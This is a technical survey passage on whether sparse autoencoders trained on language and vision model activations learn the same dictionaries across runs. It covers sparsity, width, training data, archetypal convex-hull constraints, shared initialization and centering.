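On language models, the evidence favors L1 over TopK for agreement, as long as training keeps the L1 latents alive. The exact sparsity of TopK codes doesn't guarantee a better dictionary. L1 reconstructs activations less accurately, but the two methods take similar compute. In Choi and colleagues' timings on Pythia-160M, a training step took 0.32 microseconds per token for the smallest L1 SAE and 0.36 for the TopK SAE.

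### The number of active latents

TopK SAEs agree less as $k$ grows. In the GPT-2 comparison, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%, and Paulo and Belrose found the same trend on Pythia-160M. However, unexplained variance was higher at $k = 32$ (13.8%) than at $k = 80$ (9.8%).

Lim and colleagues tried much larger values of $k$ on Pythia-70M, with three seeds and 8,192 latents. After a billion tokens, 64% of latents recurred in both other runs at $k=64$ and 56% at $k=128$, but only 3.4% at $k=256$. Dead latents explain part of the drop, since 69% of the latents at $k=256$ never fired, but only about 16% of those that did fire recurred in both other runs. The 0.7 threshold did not cause the drop. When Lim and colleagues set a separate threshold for each $k$, based on how similar unrelated atoms were, at most 15% of the latents at $k=256$ had a match, compared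 with 66% to 84% at the smaller values.

A likely reason is that $k=256$ is barely sparse in this model. Its activations have 512 dimensions, so the SAE can use half as many atoms as there are dimensions on every input. Many different dictionaries can then reconstruct the activations well, and the data only weakly determine which one the SAE learns.

Song and colleagues argue that too small a $k$ also hurts, because the SAE must then merge concepts or leave some out. Their main evidence is the artificial test in which recovery peaked at the true sparsity. Their results on real models are mixed. The smallest $k$ gave the highest agreement on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma 2 2B, tested with only two seeds, agreement was higher at $k=80$ than at 20 or 40. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so $k=80$ is about 3.5% of them. The smallest $k$ was 4.2% of the dimensions in the GPT-2 comparison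 and 12.5% on Pythia-70M, so both sweeps may have started too high to show agreement falling at small $k$.

Runs can therefore agree closely even when $k$ is too small. Song and colleagues treat high agreement with poor reconstruction as a warning sign, because the SAE may be learning the same incomplete set of concepts in every run.

### Width and layer

In Paulo and Belrose's sweep on Pythia-160M, SAEs with more latents shared a smaller fraction of them across runs. Their headline figure was also lower for wider SAEs (30%, versus 42% for narrower ones), but the wider SAEs were trained on a different language model. They concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale.

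Gerasimov and colleagues got a less uniform result when they varied width in three models:

| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 latents | Unstable, 65,536 latents | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% | 33.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-2, 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 43.2% |
| GPT-2, 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Pythia-160M, 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% | 42.1% | 63.4% |
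| Pythia-160M, 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Pythia-160M, 10 | 6.4% | 11.4% | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 68.1% | 50.9% |

The stable share fell with width in seven of the nine cases, which broadly supports Paulo and Belrose. The unstable share rose in five cases and fell in four. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it jumped from 9.6% at 32,768 latents to 46.8% in the widest SAEs. This jump is an outlier in the table and may reflect a training failure, such as a large number of dead latents.

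A wider SAE can have more stable latents even if they make up a smaller share of its dictionary. At layer 7 of GPT-2, the number of stable latents grew from about 7,300 to 28,300 as the width quadrupled, and it grew in all the other rows too. Someone who wants as many reproducible latents as possible, and can do enough runs to identify them, is better off with a wide SAE. This may not carry over to image models, where Choi and colleagues found that for most existing SAEs the number of atoms with a consistent match grew slowly with width or stopped growing.

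Part of the effect of width may be an effect of training length. When $k$ and the number of tokens stay the same, quadrupling the width makes the average latent fire a quarter as often during training, so it gets a quarter as many updates. No sweep here scaled the training data with the width to separate the two effects.

Layer can affect agreement more than width does. In GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 latents, the share of unstable latents was 21.9% at layer 4 and 3.1% at layer 10. This share also falls with depth in Gemma, but not consistently in Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose found roughly constant overlap across the middle layers and less in the early layers and the last layer. An agreement score from one layer is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the model.

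### Training length

Longer training can increase agreement between runs, most of all at the start. On Pythia-70M at $k=64$, Lim and colleagues looked at latents that recurred in both other runs or in neither. The share that recurred in both was 15% after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. At $k=256$ this share stayed near zero throughout, so more training did not make up for a poor choice of sparsity.

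Gerasimov and colleagues extended training on GPT-2 from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share dropped early and then leveled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising at a slowing rate. Extra training seems to help latents that already recur in many runs and to do little for those that almost never recur. This fits the idea that runs divide up a shared region differently, which more data would not change.

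The 8% figure comes from one layer, one width and one value of $k$, and the variation between layers shows that other settings would level off at different values. It also excludes latents that recur in only some runs. Still, this figure and the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found after 8 billion tokens make it unlikely that short training is the only cause of disagreement. Short training does reduce agreement, though. Some of Song and colleagues' architectures, including BatchTopK, were still gaining agreement when training stopped at 500 million tokens, so their ranking of architectures might change with longer training.

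### The training text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs become unstable when their training text falls outside the language model's distribution. They had each language model generate the text for training its SAEs, given only the token that marks the beginning of a document. They then trained pairs of TopK SAEs with different seeds, mostly on 100 million tokens, and counted the latents with a one-to-one match of at least 0.7.

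They first compared this text with collections of instructions and answers, which the Pythia models had not been trained to handle:

| Training text | Shared, Pythia 1.4B | Shared, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

Each model's own text gave the highest agreement, but on the smaller model its lead over two of the three collections was at most 0.1 points. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so a lead that small is not evidence of a difference. The results for the larger model are clearer. A model's own text also gave higher agreement than text generated by the other Pythia model, by 6 points for the larger model and 3 for the smaller.

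Self-generated text lost its advantage when compared with ordinary web text. Cho and colleagues trained SAEs for five models on self-generated text and on two standard collections, the Pile and FineWeb. Self-generated text gave the lowest overlap of the three in four models and came second in GPT-2. On Llama 3.2 3B, it yielded 18% shared latents, against 22% for either web collection. They reason that web text already resembles what these models learned from, and that their generated text was not varied enough. The opening tokens in Gemma's text, for example, covered only 0.4% of the vocabulary. Most researchers already train SAEs on web text, and this experiment gives them no reason to switch to self-generated text to improve agreement.

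In this experiment, the shared fraction varied much more between models than between texts. On the Pile, it was 54% for GPT-2 and 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models differ in size, but Cho and colleagues also trained the Llama SAEs with a learning rate less than a third as high, a larger $k$ and only slightly more data. Those SAEs probably stayed closer to their random starting weights. Results for Gemma 2 2B also suggest that short training held the scores down. On FineWeb, Cho and colleagues found that two runs at layer 20 shared 42% of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs of similar width at layer 18 on ten times as many tokens from the same collection, and found that 68% of latents recurred in at least 95% of runs.

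## Restricting atoms to the convex hull of the data

Even with the best settings, an atom can point anywhere in activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, see this freedom as a main cause of disagreement between runs. An atom can settle in a direction that the model never uses, and the seed influences which direction. They therefore build each atom as a weighted average of real activations. Their experiments use image models, mainly DINOv2. When they trained two ordinary SAEs on DINOv2, the second most important atom for the class "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in the other. The best match had a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

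### Archetypal analysis

The constraint comes from a statistical method that Cutler and Breiman (1994) developed in *Archetypal Analysis* to choose representative days for simulating ozone chemistry over Los Angeles. Simulating one day took about a day of computing, so researchers could simulate only a few. Cutler and Breiman illustrated the method with six head measurements from each of 200 Swiss soldiers. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gave patterns that no real head could have, including some with a negative distance between two points on the head.

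Archetypal analysis avoids this with two constraints. Each archetype must be a weighted average of real heads, and each real head must be approximately a weighted average of the archetypes. The weights in both averages are nonnegative and sum to one. The set of all such averages of some points is their convex hull:

$$\text{conv}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \left\{ \sum_j w_j x_j \;:\; w_j \ge 0,\; \sum_j w_j = 1 \right\}$$

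The convex hull of points on a sheet of paper is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Cutler and Breiman proved that if there are at least two archetypes, but fewer archetypes than data points on the hull's boundary, the best archetypes can always lie on that boundary. Archetypes are therefore extreme cases, and a few outliers can shift them.

Even with the constraint, the result depended on the starting point. Cutler and Breiman ran their algorithm from 500 random starts on each of three datasets. With two archetypes, every run found the best solution. With five, between 45% and 76% of the runs got stuck in a worse one, depending on the dataset. They therefore ran the algorithm repeatedly and kept the best fit. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) describes conditions under which the solution is unique apart from the order of the archetypes,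 but the optimization is nonconvex and may not reach it. An SAE has thousands of atoms, so there was little reason to expect the hull constraint alone to make its runs agree.

### An archetypal dictionary

Let $A$ now be the matrix of activations, with one activation per row, and let $D$ be the dictionary, with one atom per row. An archetypal SAE, or A-SAE, sets

$$D = WA$$

where $W$ is row-stochastic, meaning that its entries are nonnegative and each row sums to one. Row $i$ of $W$ contains the weights that mix the activations into atom $i$, so every atom lies in the convex hull of the data. The encoder and the sparsity rule stay as they were, and the method works with TopK, JumpReLU or other SAEs.

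An A-SAE keeps only the first of Cutler and Breiman's two constraints. Its latent activations are nonnegative but need not sum to one, so a reconstruction can be any nonnegative combination of real activations. These combinations form a cone with its tip at the origin.

Fel and colleagues use the training update to explain how free atoms leave the data. If $Z$ holds the latent activations for all inputs, a gradient step on the reconstruction error moves the dictionary in proportion to

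$$Z^\top A - Z^\top Z D$$

The first term pulls each atom toward the activations on which its latent fires. The second subtracts the atom and the atoms of latents that fire at the same time. Subtraction can move an atom outside the cone, and the amount subtracted depends on the current dictionary, which was initialized at random. Fel and colleagues suggest that this term could account for the disagreement between runs. It follows from this argument that atoms can leave the cone, but not that they will leave it in different directions in two runs.

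They also prove a bound on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be. For two runs on identical data with $m$ atoms, it reduces to

$$\|D - D'\|_F \le 2\sqrt{m}\,\|A\|_F$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This bound is too loose to explain any agreement. No atom in the hull is longer than the longest activation, so any two dictionaries in the hull satisfy it, however different they are. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments.

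### Centroids in place of the full data

The matrix $W$ needs one weight for each pair of atom and activation. DINOv2 produces over 250 million activations for the ImageNet training images, so a dictionary of 2,000 atoms would need over 500 billion weights. Fel and colleagues first compress the data with k-means, which sorts the activations into clusters and represents each cluster by its average, called a centroid. Their 32,000 centroids form the rows of a matrix $C$, and they set $D = WC$. This reduces $W$ to 64 million weights.

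Each centroid is an average of activations, so the hull of $C$ lies inside the hull of $A$ and is usually smaller. If $C$ contained all the corners of the hull of $A$, the SAE would lose nothing, but finding the corners is impractical in 768 dimensions. K-means doesn't look for them, since clustering identifies typical cases, whereas archetypal analysis identifies extreme ones (Alcacer and colleagues). Fel and colleagues still got better results from k-means than from four alternatives, including one that compressed the data to 10 dimensions and kept the corners of the hull there.

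During training, $C$ stays fixed and $W$ changes. An update can make some weights in $W$ negative or stop a row from summing to one, so at every step the code sets negative weights to zero and divides each row by its sum. For example, the row (0.5, −0.1, 0.7) becomes (0.5, 0, 0.7) and then about (0.42, 0, 0.58).

To make up for the smaller hull, the relaxed version, RA-SAE, gives each atom a small trainable shift:

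$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \|\Lambda_i\|_2 \le \delta$$

Whenever $\Lambda_i$, the shift of atom $i$, grows longer than $\delta$, the code shrinks it back to length $\delta$. The paper's formula bounds the squared norm instead, which makes no difference at the code's default of $\delta = 1$. In tests on DINOv2, the relaxation brought reconstruction close to that of an unconstrained TopK SAE while agreement stayed high.

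A small example shows what the hull and the relaxation allow. Suppose there are two dimensions and two centroids, (2, 0) and (0, 2). The weights (0.25, 0.75) give the atom

$$0.25\,(2, 0) + 0.75\,(0, 2) = (0.5, 1.5)$$

Every possible atom lies on the line segment between the two centroids, so its coordinates are nonnegative and it cannot point in the direction (1, −1). With $\delta = 0.5$, an atom at (2, 0) can move to any point within 0.5 of it. The farthest it can turn below the first axis is $\arcsin(0.5/2)$, or about 14.5 degrees, at roughly (1.88, −0.48). Turning it 45 degrees, to the direction (1, −1), would require a $\delta$ of 1.41. The same $\delta$ can turn a short atom further than a long one, so its effect depends on the scale of the activations.

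### When the hull contains the origin

The example excludes the direction (1, −1) only because the origin lies outside the hull. With a third centroid at (−2, −2), the three centroids average to zero, and mixing them can produce an atom in any direction. For example, the weights (2/3, 0, 1/3) give (0.67, −0.67), which points along (1, −1).

The same happens with real activations after centering, which subtracts their average. This average lies within the hull, and centering moves it to the origin. If the activations span the whole space, the hull then surrounds the origin and contains short atoms in every direction. The centroids have the same average when weighted by cluster size, so replacing $A$ with $C$ doesn't change this. The hull still limits how long an atom can be, but a latent can compensate for a short atom by activating more strongly. In the group's public code, documented in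 the Kempner Institute's *Relaxed Archetypal Dictionary*, a trainable multiplier can also lengthen atoms beyond the hull.

Fel and colleagues state that they standardized each coordinate of the activations, which includes centering. If they did, the constraint did not strictly rule out any direction. Brzozowski and Chung found no centering or standardization in the public notebook or library. Without centering, the hull can exclude directions, but cosines between atoms can be misleadingly high.

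An atom can also lie in the hull without resembling any one activation. An equal mixture of 100 perpendicular activations of the same length has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each of them. Researchers therefore have to measure how close trained atoms stay to the data.

### Agreement and reconstruction on DINOv2

Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on the same data, changing only the seed. They report a similar trend for ordinary SAEs when they altered 5% or 10% of the data. As they define it, their agreement score equals PW-MCC. The main comparison uses 2,000 atoms and includes two older methods that, like SAEs, rebuild activations from nonnegative amounts of each atom. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (semi-NMF) does not constrain the atoms, while convex NMF builds them from the data.

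| Method | Agreement | Explained variance | Distance from data | Stable rank | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.710 | 83.9% | 0.451 | 86.8 | 0.838 |
| TopK | 0.542 | 89.5% | 0.551 | 141.6 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU | 0.539 | 89.9% | 0.551 | 128.0 | 0.560 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% | 0.430 | 5.4 | 0.999 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% | 0.087 | 6.7 | 0.999 |
| RA-SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% | 0.060 | 5.9 | 0.973 |

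The RA-SAE, built on a TopK SAE, raised agreement from 0.542 to 0.927 and lost only 0.2 percentage points of explained variance. About 2% of its latents were dead, compared with none for TopK. The older methods had equally high agreement but reconstructed much less accurately. If the agreement is real evidence of convergence, this is a far better trade-off than any change of architecture or sparsity achieved on GPT-2. Fel and colleagues also report gains on two benchmarks that test whether the atoms capture the right concepts.

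Distance from the data is one minus the average cosine between each atom and its nearest real activation. This cosine averaged 0.94 for the RA-SAE and 0.45 for TopK, so the RA-SAE's atoms stayed close to the data in practice. However, runs can agree without this closeness. For example, Semi-NMF's atoms were unrestricted and lay almost as far from the data as the L1 SAE's, yet the agreement between its runs was 0.925.

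The TopK baseline may be weaker than it needed to be. It used about 10% of its latents on each input, or 200 atoms in a 768-dimensional space. On Pythia-70M, agreement between TopK SAEs was already falling when the number of active latents reached a quarter of the number of dimensions. Choi and colleagues point out that studies of consistency differ in dictionary size, sparsity and training, so it is unclear whether the reported gains would hold under matched settings.

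The constraint adds little computation to the use of a finished SAE, because the code merges $W$, $C$ and $\Lambda$ into an ordinary dictionary after training. But $W$ can be very large during training. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) later trained an archetypal dictionary of 32,000 atoms on DINOv2 using 128,000 centroids. Its $W$ had about 4.1 billion weights, whereas an unconstrained dictionary of that size has 25 million. The archetypal dictionary explained over 88% of the variance with only eight active latents per image patch.

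### Similar atoms and a shared direction

The three methods with high agreement also learn dictionaries with a very different shape from those of the three methods with low agreement. The high-agreement dictionaries have a coherence, the highest absolute cosine between any two atoms in one dictionary, of at least 0.97. Coherence measures only the most similar of about two million pairs, so the RA-SAE has at least one pair of near-duplicates, but not necessarily many. Large groups of similar atoms would inflate the agreement score, just as duplicates can in L1 SAEs.

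Stable rank describes the dictionary as a whole. It is the atoms' total squared length divided by the part that lies along their single strongest common direction:

$$\text{stable rank}(D) = \frac{\|D\|_F^2}{\|D\|_2^2}$$

One direction accounts for about 17% of the total for the RA-SAE, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Yet the effective rank, which measures how evenly the atoms spread over all directions, is not much lower for the RA-SAE (310) than for TopK (372). So the RA-SAE's atoms still cover many dimensions but are concentrated along one or a few of them. Fel and colleagues regard a low stable rank as a sign of useful structure, such as broader concepts that several atoms share.

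The shared direction may also inflate the cosines, as Brzozowski and Chung found for cluster centers on Pythia-160M. For DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits, the average cosine between centroids was 0.298 before centering and about zero after. But the effect is probably too small to explain the RA-SAE's score. If its atoms have equal length, a stable rank of 5.9 limits the average cosine between them to 0.17. Removing a shared component of that size from every atom would only lower an agreement of 0.927 to about 0.91.

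The shared starting dictionary is a more serious concern. The published code initializes $W$ as the identity matrix, so each atom begins at the corresponding centroid. With the same centroids in every run, the seed changes only the encoder's starting weights and the order of the data. Brzozowski and Chung argue that the runs agree because of this shared starting point, not because of the convex hull.

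## Whether agreement comes from a shared starting point

Two trained dictionaries can be similar because training made them converge or because they started out similar. Brzozowski and Chung call agreement at the end of training "stability" and convergence between runs "stabilization", and they argue that only stabilization is evidence about the data. If two runs start from unrelated dictionaries and become similar, something common to both must have led them to the same atoms, and the training data are the obvious candidate. Two runs that start from the same dictionary can end up similar simply because training did not move the atoms very far.

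Archetypal SAE runs with the same centroids start from the same dictionary whatever the seed, so their agreement begins at exactly 1. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, the mixing weights $W$ begin as the identity matrix and the shifts $\Lambda$ at zero, so the starting dictionary $WC + \Lambda$ is the centroid matrix $C$, or its first rows if there are fewer atoms than centroids. The ordinary SAEs in their comparison began with random dictionaries, whose agreement is close to chance. Training raised the agreement of the TopK runs from about 0.1 to 0.542. If the RA-SAE runs shared their centroids, training lowered their agreement from 1 to 0.927.

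### Following the distance through training

To see whether runs converge, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160M for 50 million tokens. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, with 20 active per token. Every 100 steps they measured the distance between the two dictionaries, defined as one minus the mean maximum cosine similarity.

Two ordinary TopK SAEs with different random starts ended at a distance of about 0.17 (a mean maximum cosine of 0.83). For the archetypal SAEs, Brzozowski and Chung replaced the usual start with random values of $W$ and $\Lambda$ in each run. Two archetypal SAEs started this way were about 0.88 apart at first, roughly the distance between unrelated directions in 768 dimensions, and ended about 0.35 apart. Two archetypal SAEs with the usual shared start stayed at zero distance throughout.

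Brzozowski and Chung consider the archetypal pair with random starts decisive. It does show that the convex hull gave the runs no extra help in reaching the same dictionary, since unconstrained runs agreed more closely. It is weaker evidence that the hull slows convergence in general. A random mixture of thousands of centered centroids lies near the origin, so the archetypal runs may have started from a worse position than the TopK runs. They also had to adjust 4,096 mixing weights per atom. Training was short, at 50 million tokens, and on Pythia-70M agreement was still rising long after that point. Brzozowski and Chung accept that longer training could change which runs agree more.

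The flat line at zero is also odd because different encoders should push two dictionaries at least slightly apart. In Brzozowski and Chung's other experiments, archetypal runs with a shared start did end with different dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung explain the flat line partly by the limit $\delta$ on each atom's shift, but the mixing weights can also move an atom, and $\delta$ does not limit them.

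### Removing the constraint and keeping the start

Brzozowski and Chung tested how removing the hull constraint while keeping the shared starting point affects agreement. Their ablation follows Fel and colleagues' public notebook, with 20 epochs of training on DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits. They also ran the same conditions on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, using Wikipedia text. Distance here is one minus the mean cosine similarity after Hungarian matching, and R² is the explained variance.

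| SAE | Distance, images | R², images | Distance, text | R², text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, constraint off | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| TopK, started from the centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Ordinary TopK SAEs initialized from the centroids agreed more across runs than archetypal SAEs did, in both settings. With the same initialization, the hull constraint made runs diverge more.

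The bottom two rows are the same experiment implemented in two ways, so they don't confirm each other. Brzozowski and Chung switched the constraint off by freezing $W$, removing the limit on $\Lambda$ and starting $\Lambda$ at $C$. That makes $\Lambda$ a free dictionary that starts at the centroids, exactly like the dictionary of the ordinary SAE in the bottom row. With the same seeds, the two programs do the same calculations and must produce the same numbers.

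Neither experiment covers every combination of start and constraint. The ablation has no archetypal SAE with a random start, and the trajectory test has no ordinary SAE with a shared start. But in the available comparisons, sharing the start always reduces the distance, and adding the constraint always increases it.

The constraint also made reconstruction worse than with a TopK SAE started from the same centroids, by about 0.03 on images and 0.16 on text. Fel and colleagues lost only 0.2 percentage points on DINOv2. The drop may be larger for language models, since Gerasimov and colleagues also tried archetypal SAEs on text and could not get competitive reconstruction.

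This evidence comes from one class of images and one layer of one language model. Brzozowski and Chung used the reference code's settings without a sweep, and each distance compares two runs. The image test also differs greatly from the original experiment. Its TopK SAE explained 57% of the variance, while Fel and colleagues' SAE, trained on all of ImageNet, explained 89.5%. Training an ordinary TopK SAE from the centroids at that scale would show how much of the 0.927 depends on the starting point. Fel and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

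The code starts every run from the same dictionary regardless of these settings. The original comparison gave one method the same starting dictionary in every run and gave the other methods random ones, so it cannot show that the hull makes independent runs agree. It is still unknown whether the hull helps or hinders convergence elsewhere.

### Why activations need centering

A simple model shows how much uncentered activations inflate cosines. Suppose each atom is the average activation $\mu$ plus a part of its own that is perpendicular to $\mu$ and has length $s$. If $c$ is the cosine between the own parts of two atoms, the cosine between the whole atoms is

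$$m + (1-m)\,c, \qquad m = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + s^2}$$

Two atoms whose own parts have nothing in common ($c = 0$) still have a cosine of $m$. If the mean is three-quarters as long as the own parts, $m$ is 0.36, which matches the average cosine that Brzozowski and Chung found between uncentered centroids on Pythia-160M. Two atoms whose own parts have a cosine of 0.53 would then pass the usual threshold of 0.7.

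The problem is worse for archetypal SAEs because their atoms start at the centroids, which include the mean, whereas an ordinary SAE can represent the mean with its bias. Brzozowski and Chung centered the activations in both of their experiments, so this effect does not explain the distances above or weaken the case for the shared start. They advise against also dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, a step described in Fel and colleagues' paper, because they consider the coordinates of a language model's activations arbitrary and think rescaling them distorts the geometry for no good reason.

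A large mean can also kill latents before training begins, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, worked out. A latent's value before the ReLU has a constant part, which depends on how well its encoder row lines up with the mean, and a part that varies with the input. If the constant part is negative enough, no input can activate the latent. Let $\gamma$ be the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. On a sample of 100,000 inputs, the expected share of latents that the ReLU silences at the start is

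$$\Phi\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is practically zero at $\gamma = 1$ and about 39% at $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for the protein-structure model AlphaFold3. In a TopK SAE, more latents die because they never rank among the $k$ largest. Subtracting the mean cut the share of dead latents at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On every language model they tried, Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents, so for text the main reason to center is to make the cosines meaningful.

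Dead atoms lower the agreement score when runs start from different random initializations, because they end up in different places. When runs share an initialization, an atom that is dead in every run stays in the same place and counts as a near-perfect match, although it represents nothing.

### Other ways to start an SAE

Most recipes for starting an SAE aim at faster training or fewer dead latents, and few researchers have checked what they do to agreement.

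| Start | What different runs have in common | Evidence on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed random dictionary | Every atom | Indirect |
| K-means centroids | Every atom, if the runs share the centroids | Tested on images and text |
| Bias at the geometric median | The bias only | None |
| Decoder as the encoder's transpose | No atoms, if the seeds differ | One test, with a second change |
| Active-subspace initialization | The subspace, but not the atoms | None |

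**A fixed random dictionary.** Using the same random weights in every run is the simplest shared start, and it best shows how runs can agree on a dictionary without learning it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, freezing the decoder at random directions and training only the other weights. They also tried a looser version, in which each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. With about 160 latents active, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 79% for the looser version and 58% for the frozen one. For BatchTopK, automatic interpretability scores were 0.90 after full training and 0.88 for the looser version.

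Korznikov and colleagues did not compare runs, but the geometry shows how much runs would agree. Two runs with the same frozen decoder would agree perfectly, even though their atoms would reflect nothing about the data. In the looser version, if two runs moved an atom in unrelated directions, its two final positions would still have a cosine of at least 0.64, compared with about 0.09 for the nearest of that many random directions. Both runs could also score well on interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues tried the looser version because they had noticed that the atoms of normally trained SAEs also stay near their starting positions while the loss levels off early. If this is common in wide SAEs, a shared random start would by itself produce much of the agreement between runs. It can't be true of all SAEs, because Brzozowski and Chung's much narrower TopK SAEs moved from chance to a mean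 maximum cosine of 0.83.

The best evidence is for starting the dictionary from k-means centroids, but it covers only runs that share the same centroids. K-means also begins from random choices, so two laboratories could get different centroids from the same activations. A stricter test would recompute the centroids with a new seed for each run. If the dictionaries then grew closer during training, the agreement would count as convergence.

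A related recipe uses individual activations. As Stevens, in *Training SAEs* (2025), describes it, each encoder row starts as a blend of a randomly chosen activation, minus the mean, and a random vector:

$$w = p\,(x - \mu) + (1-p)\,r$$

The decoder starts as the transpose of the encoder. Stevens credits Anthropic with suggesting $p = 0.8$ for SAEs. The recipe is used because it puts the weights where activations are dense, which helps training. Runs that draw different activations start from different dictionaries, and Stevens does not report whether they end up more alike.

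Bricken and colleagues, and later Gao and colleagues, initialized the decoder bias at the geometric median of the activations, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This gives runs a common center, though their atoms still start in different directions. Any effect on agreement would probably come through dead latents. Anthropic's interpretability team later switched to starting the decoder bias at zero, in two recipes published in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The April 2024 recipe also starts the encoder bias at zero, while the January 2025 recipe uses data to set the encoder bias so that about 10,000 latents initially fire on each input.

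Stevens advises readers not to worry about subtracting the mean, because the decoder bias can learn it. According to Simon and colleagues, this works only when the mean is small. At high $\gamma$ the bias learns so slowly that 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million training steps. Centering the data beforehand takes little compute and avoids the problem.

A tied start, in which the encoder and decoder begin as each other's transpose, is now standard because it reduces dead latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* has the only direct comparison of tied and separate starts, using images of handwritten digits and three seeds. Without a weight penalty, the mean maximum cosine was 0.24 with separate starts and 0.48 with a tied one. But the tied SAEs also had their atoms held at length one, so the gain may come from either change. Only 1.7% of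 latents met the strict rule that requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. On Pythia-70M, TopK SAEs with tied starts and no penalty had a mean maximum cosine of at most 0.32, so a tied start does not guarantee agreement.

**The active subspace.** Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that the outputs of attention layers vary mostly within a subspace, with an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension. Random atoms partly point outside it, where there is little to reconstruct. Active-subspace initialization finds the strongest directions in a sample of activations and projects the random starting atoms onto them:

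$$W_D \leftarrow W_D\, V V^\top, \qquad W_E = W_D^\top$$

Here $V$ holds the chosen directions, and $W_D$ and $W_E$ are the decoder and encoder weights. In SAEs with a million latents on Llama 3.1 8B, this initialization and an optimizer suited to sparse updates together reduced dead latents from 87% to below 1%. Wang and colleagues used three seeds to put error bars on dead latents and reconstruction, but did not use them to compare dictionaries. Fewer dead latents should help runs agree, but the atoms still start in random directions within the subspace. For activations without such a subspace, Wang and colleagues found little benefit.

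### What a shared start is good for

A shared starting point makes it easier to reuse labels across runs. If latent 17 begins at the same place in two runs and does not move far, it probably has the same meaning in both, and nobody needs to match the dictionaries first. A team that retrains its SAE on more text, or after a small update to the language model, could keep most of its labels and recheck only the latents whose atoms or activations have changed. Some rechecking is necessary even when the average distance is as low as 0.068, because a few atoms can move a long way while the average stays low.

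A shared start adds less to replication by other laboratories. They can use it only if the first laboratory publishes the starting weights or the centroids, and that laboratory could publish the finished SAE instead. The shared start becomes useful when another laboratory has to train a new SAE, for example on a different version of the model.

Agreement between runs that share a starting point does not show that the data determine the dictionary. In the rabbit experiment, TopK SAEs with random starts explained 57.3% of the variance and those started from the centroids explained 57.0%, but two random-start runs were 0.433 apart. Many dictionaries therefore fit these activations about equally well, and starting from the centroids only determines which one every run finds. On Pythia-160M, SAEs with random starts reconstructed slightly better than those started from the centroids.

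It is better evidence if runs start apart and grow closer during training, which researchers can check by reporting the distance between dictionaries both before and after training. But the runs share an architecture, loss and optimizer as well as data, and any of these could favor certain atoms. If the activations are not centered, the distance can also fall because atoms in both runs turn toward the mean activation.

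## Tying encoder to decoder and penalizing weights

Archetypal SAEs constrain the atoms but not the encoder. Other proposals address the loose connection between the encoder and the atoms. The usual loss depends only on reconstruction and sparsity, and many combinations of encoder and decoder weights do about equally well on both. If this freedom is why runs learn different dictionaries, a small constraint during training might make them agree without shared centroids or repeated runs. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) couples each encoder row to its atom. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook) penalizes large weights.

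### The alignment score

Brzozowski and Chung begin with a number that anyone can compute from a single finished SAE. For a latent with encoder row $w_i$ and atom $a_i$, the alignment score is

$$s_i = w_i \cdot a_i$$

The score measures how strongly a latent responds to its own atom. If the score is 1, adding the atom to an activation at strength 3 raises the latent's value before the ReLU by 3. If the score is 0, the latent doesn't detect the direction it writes. Unlike a cosine, the score depends on the size of the response as well as its direction.

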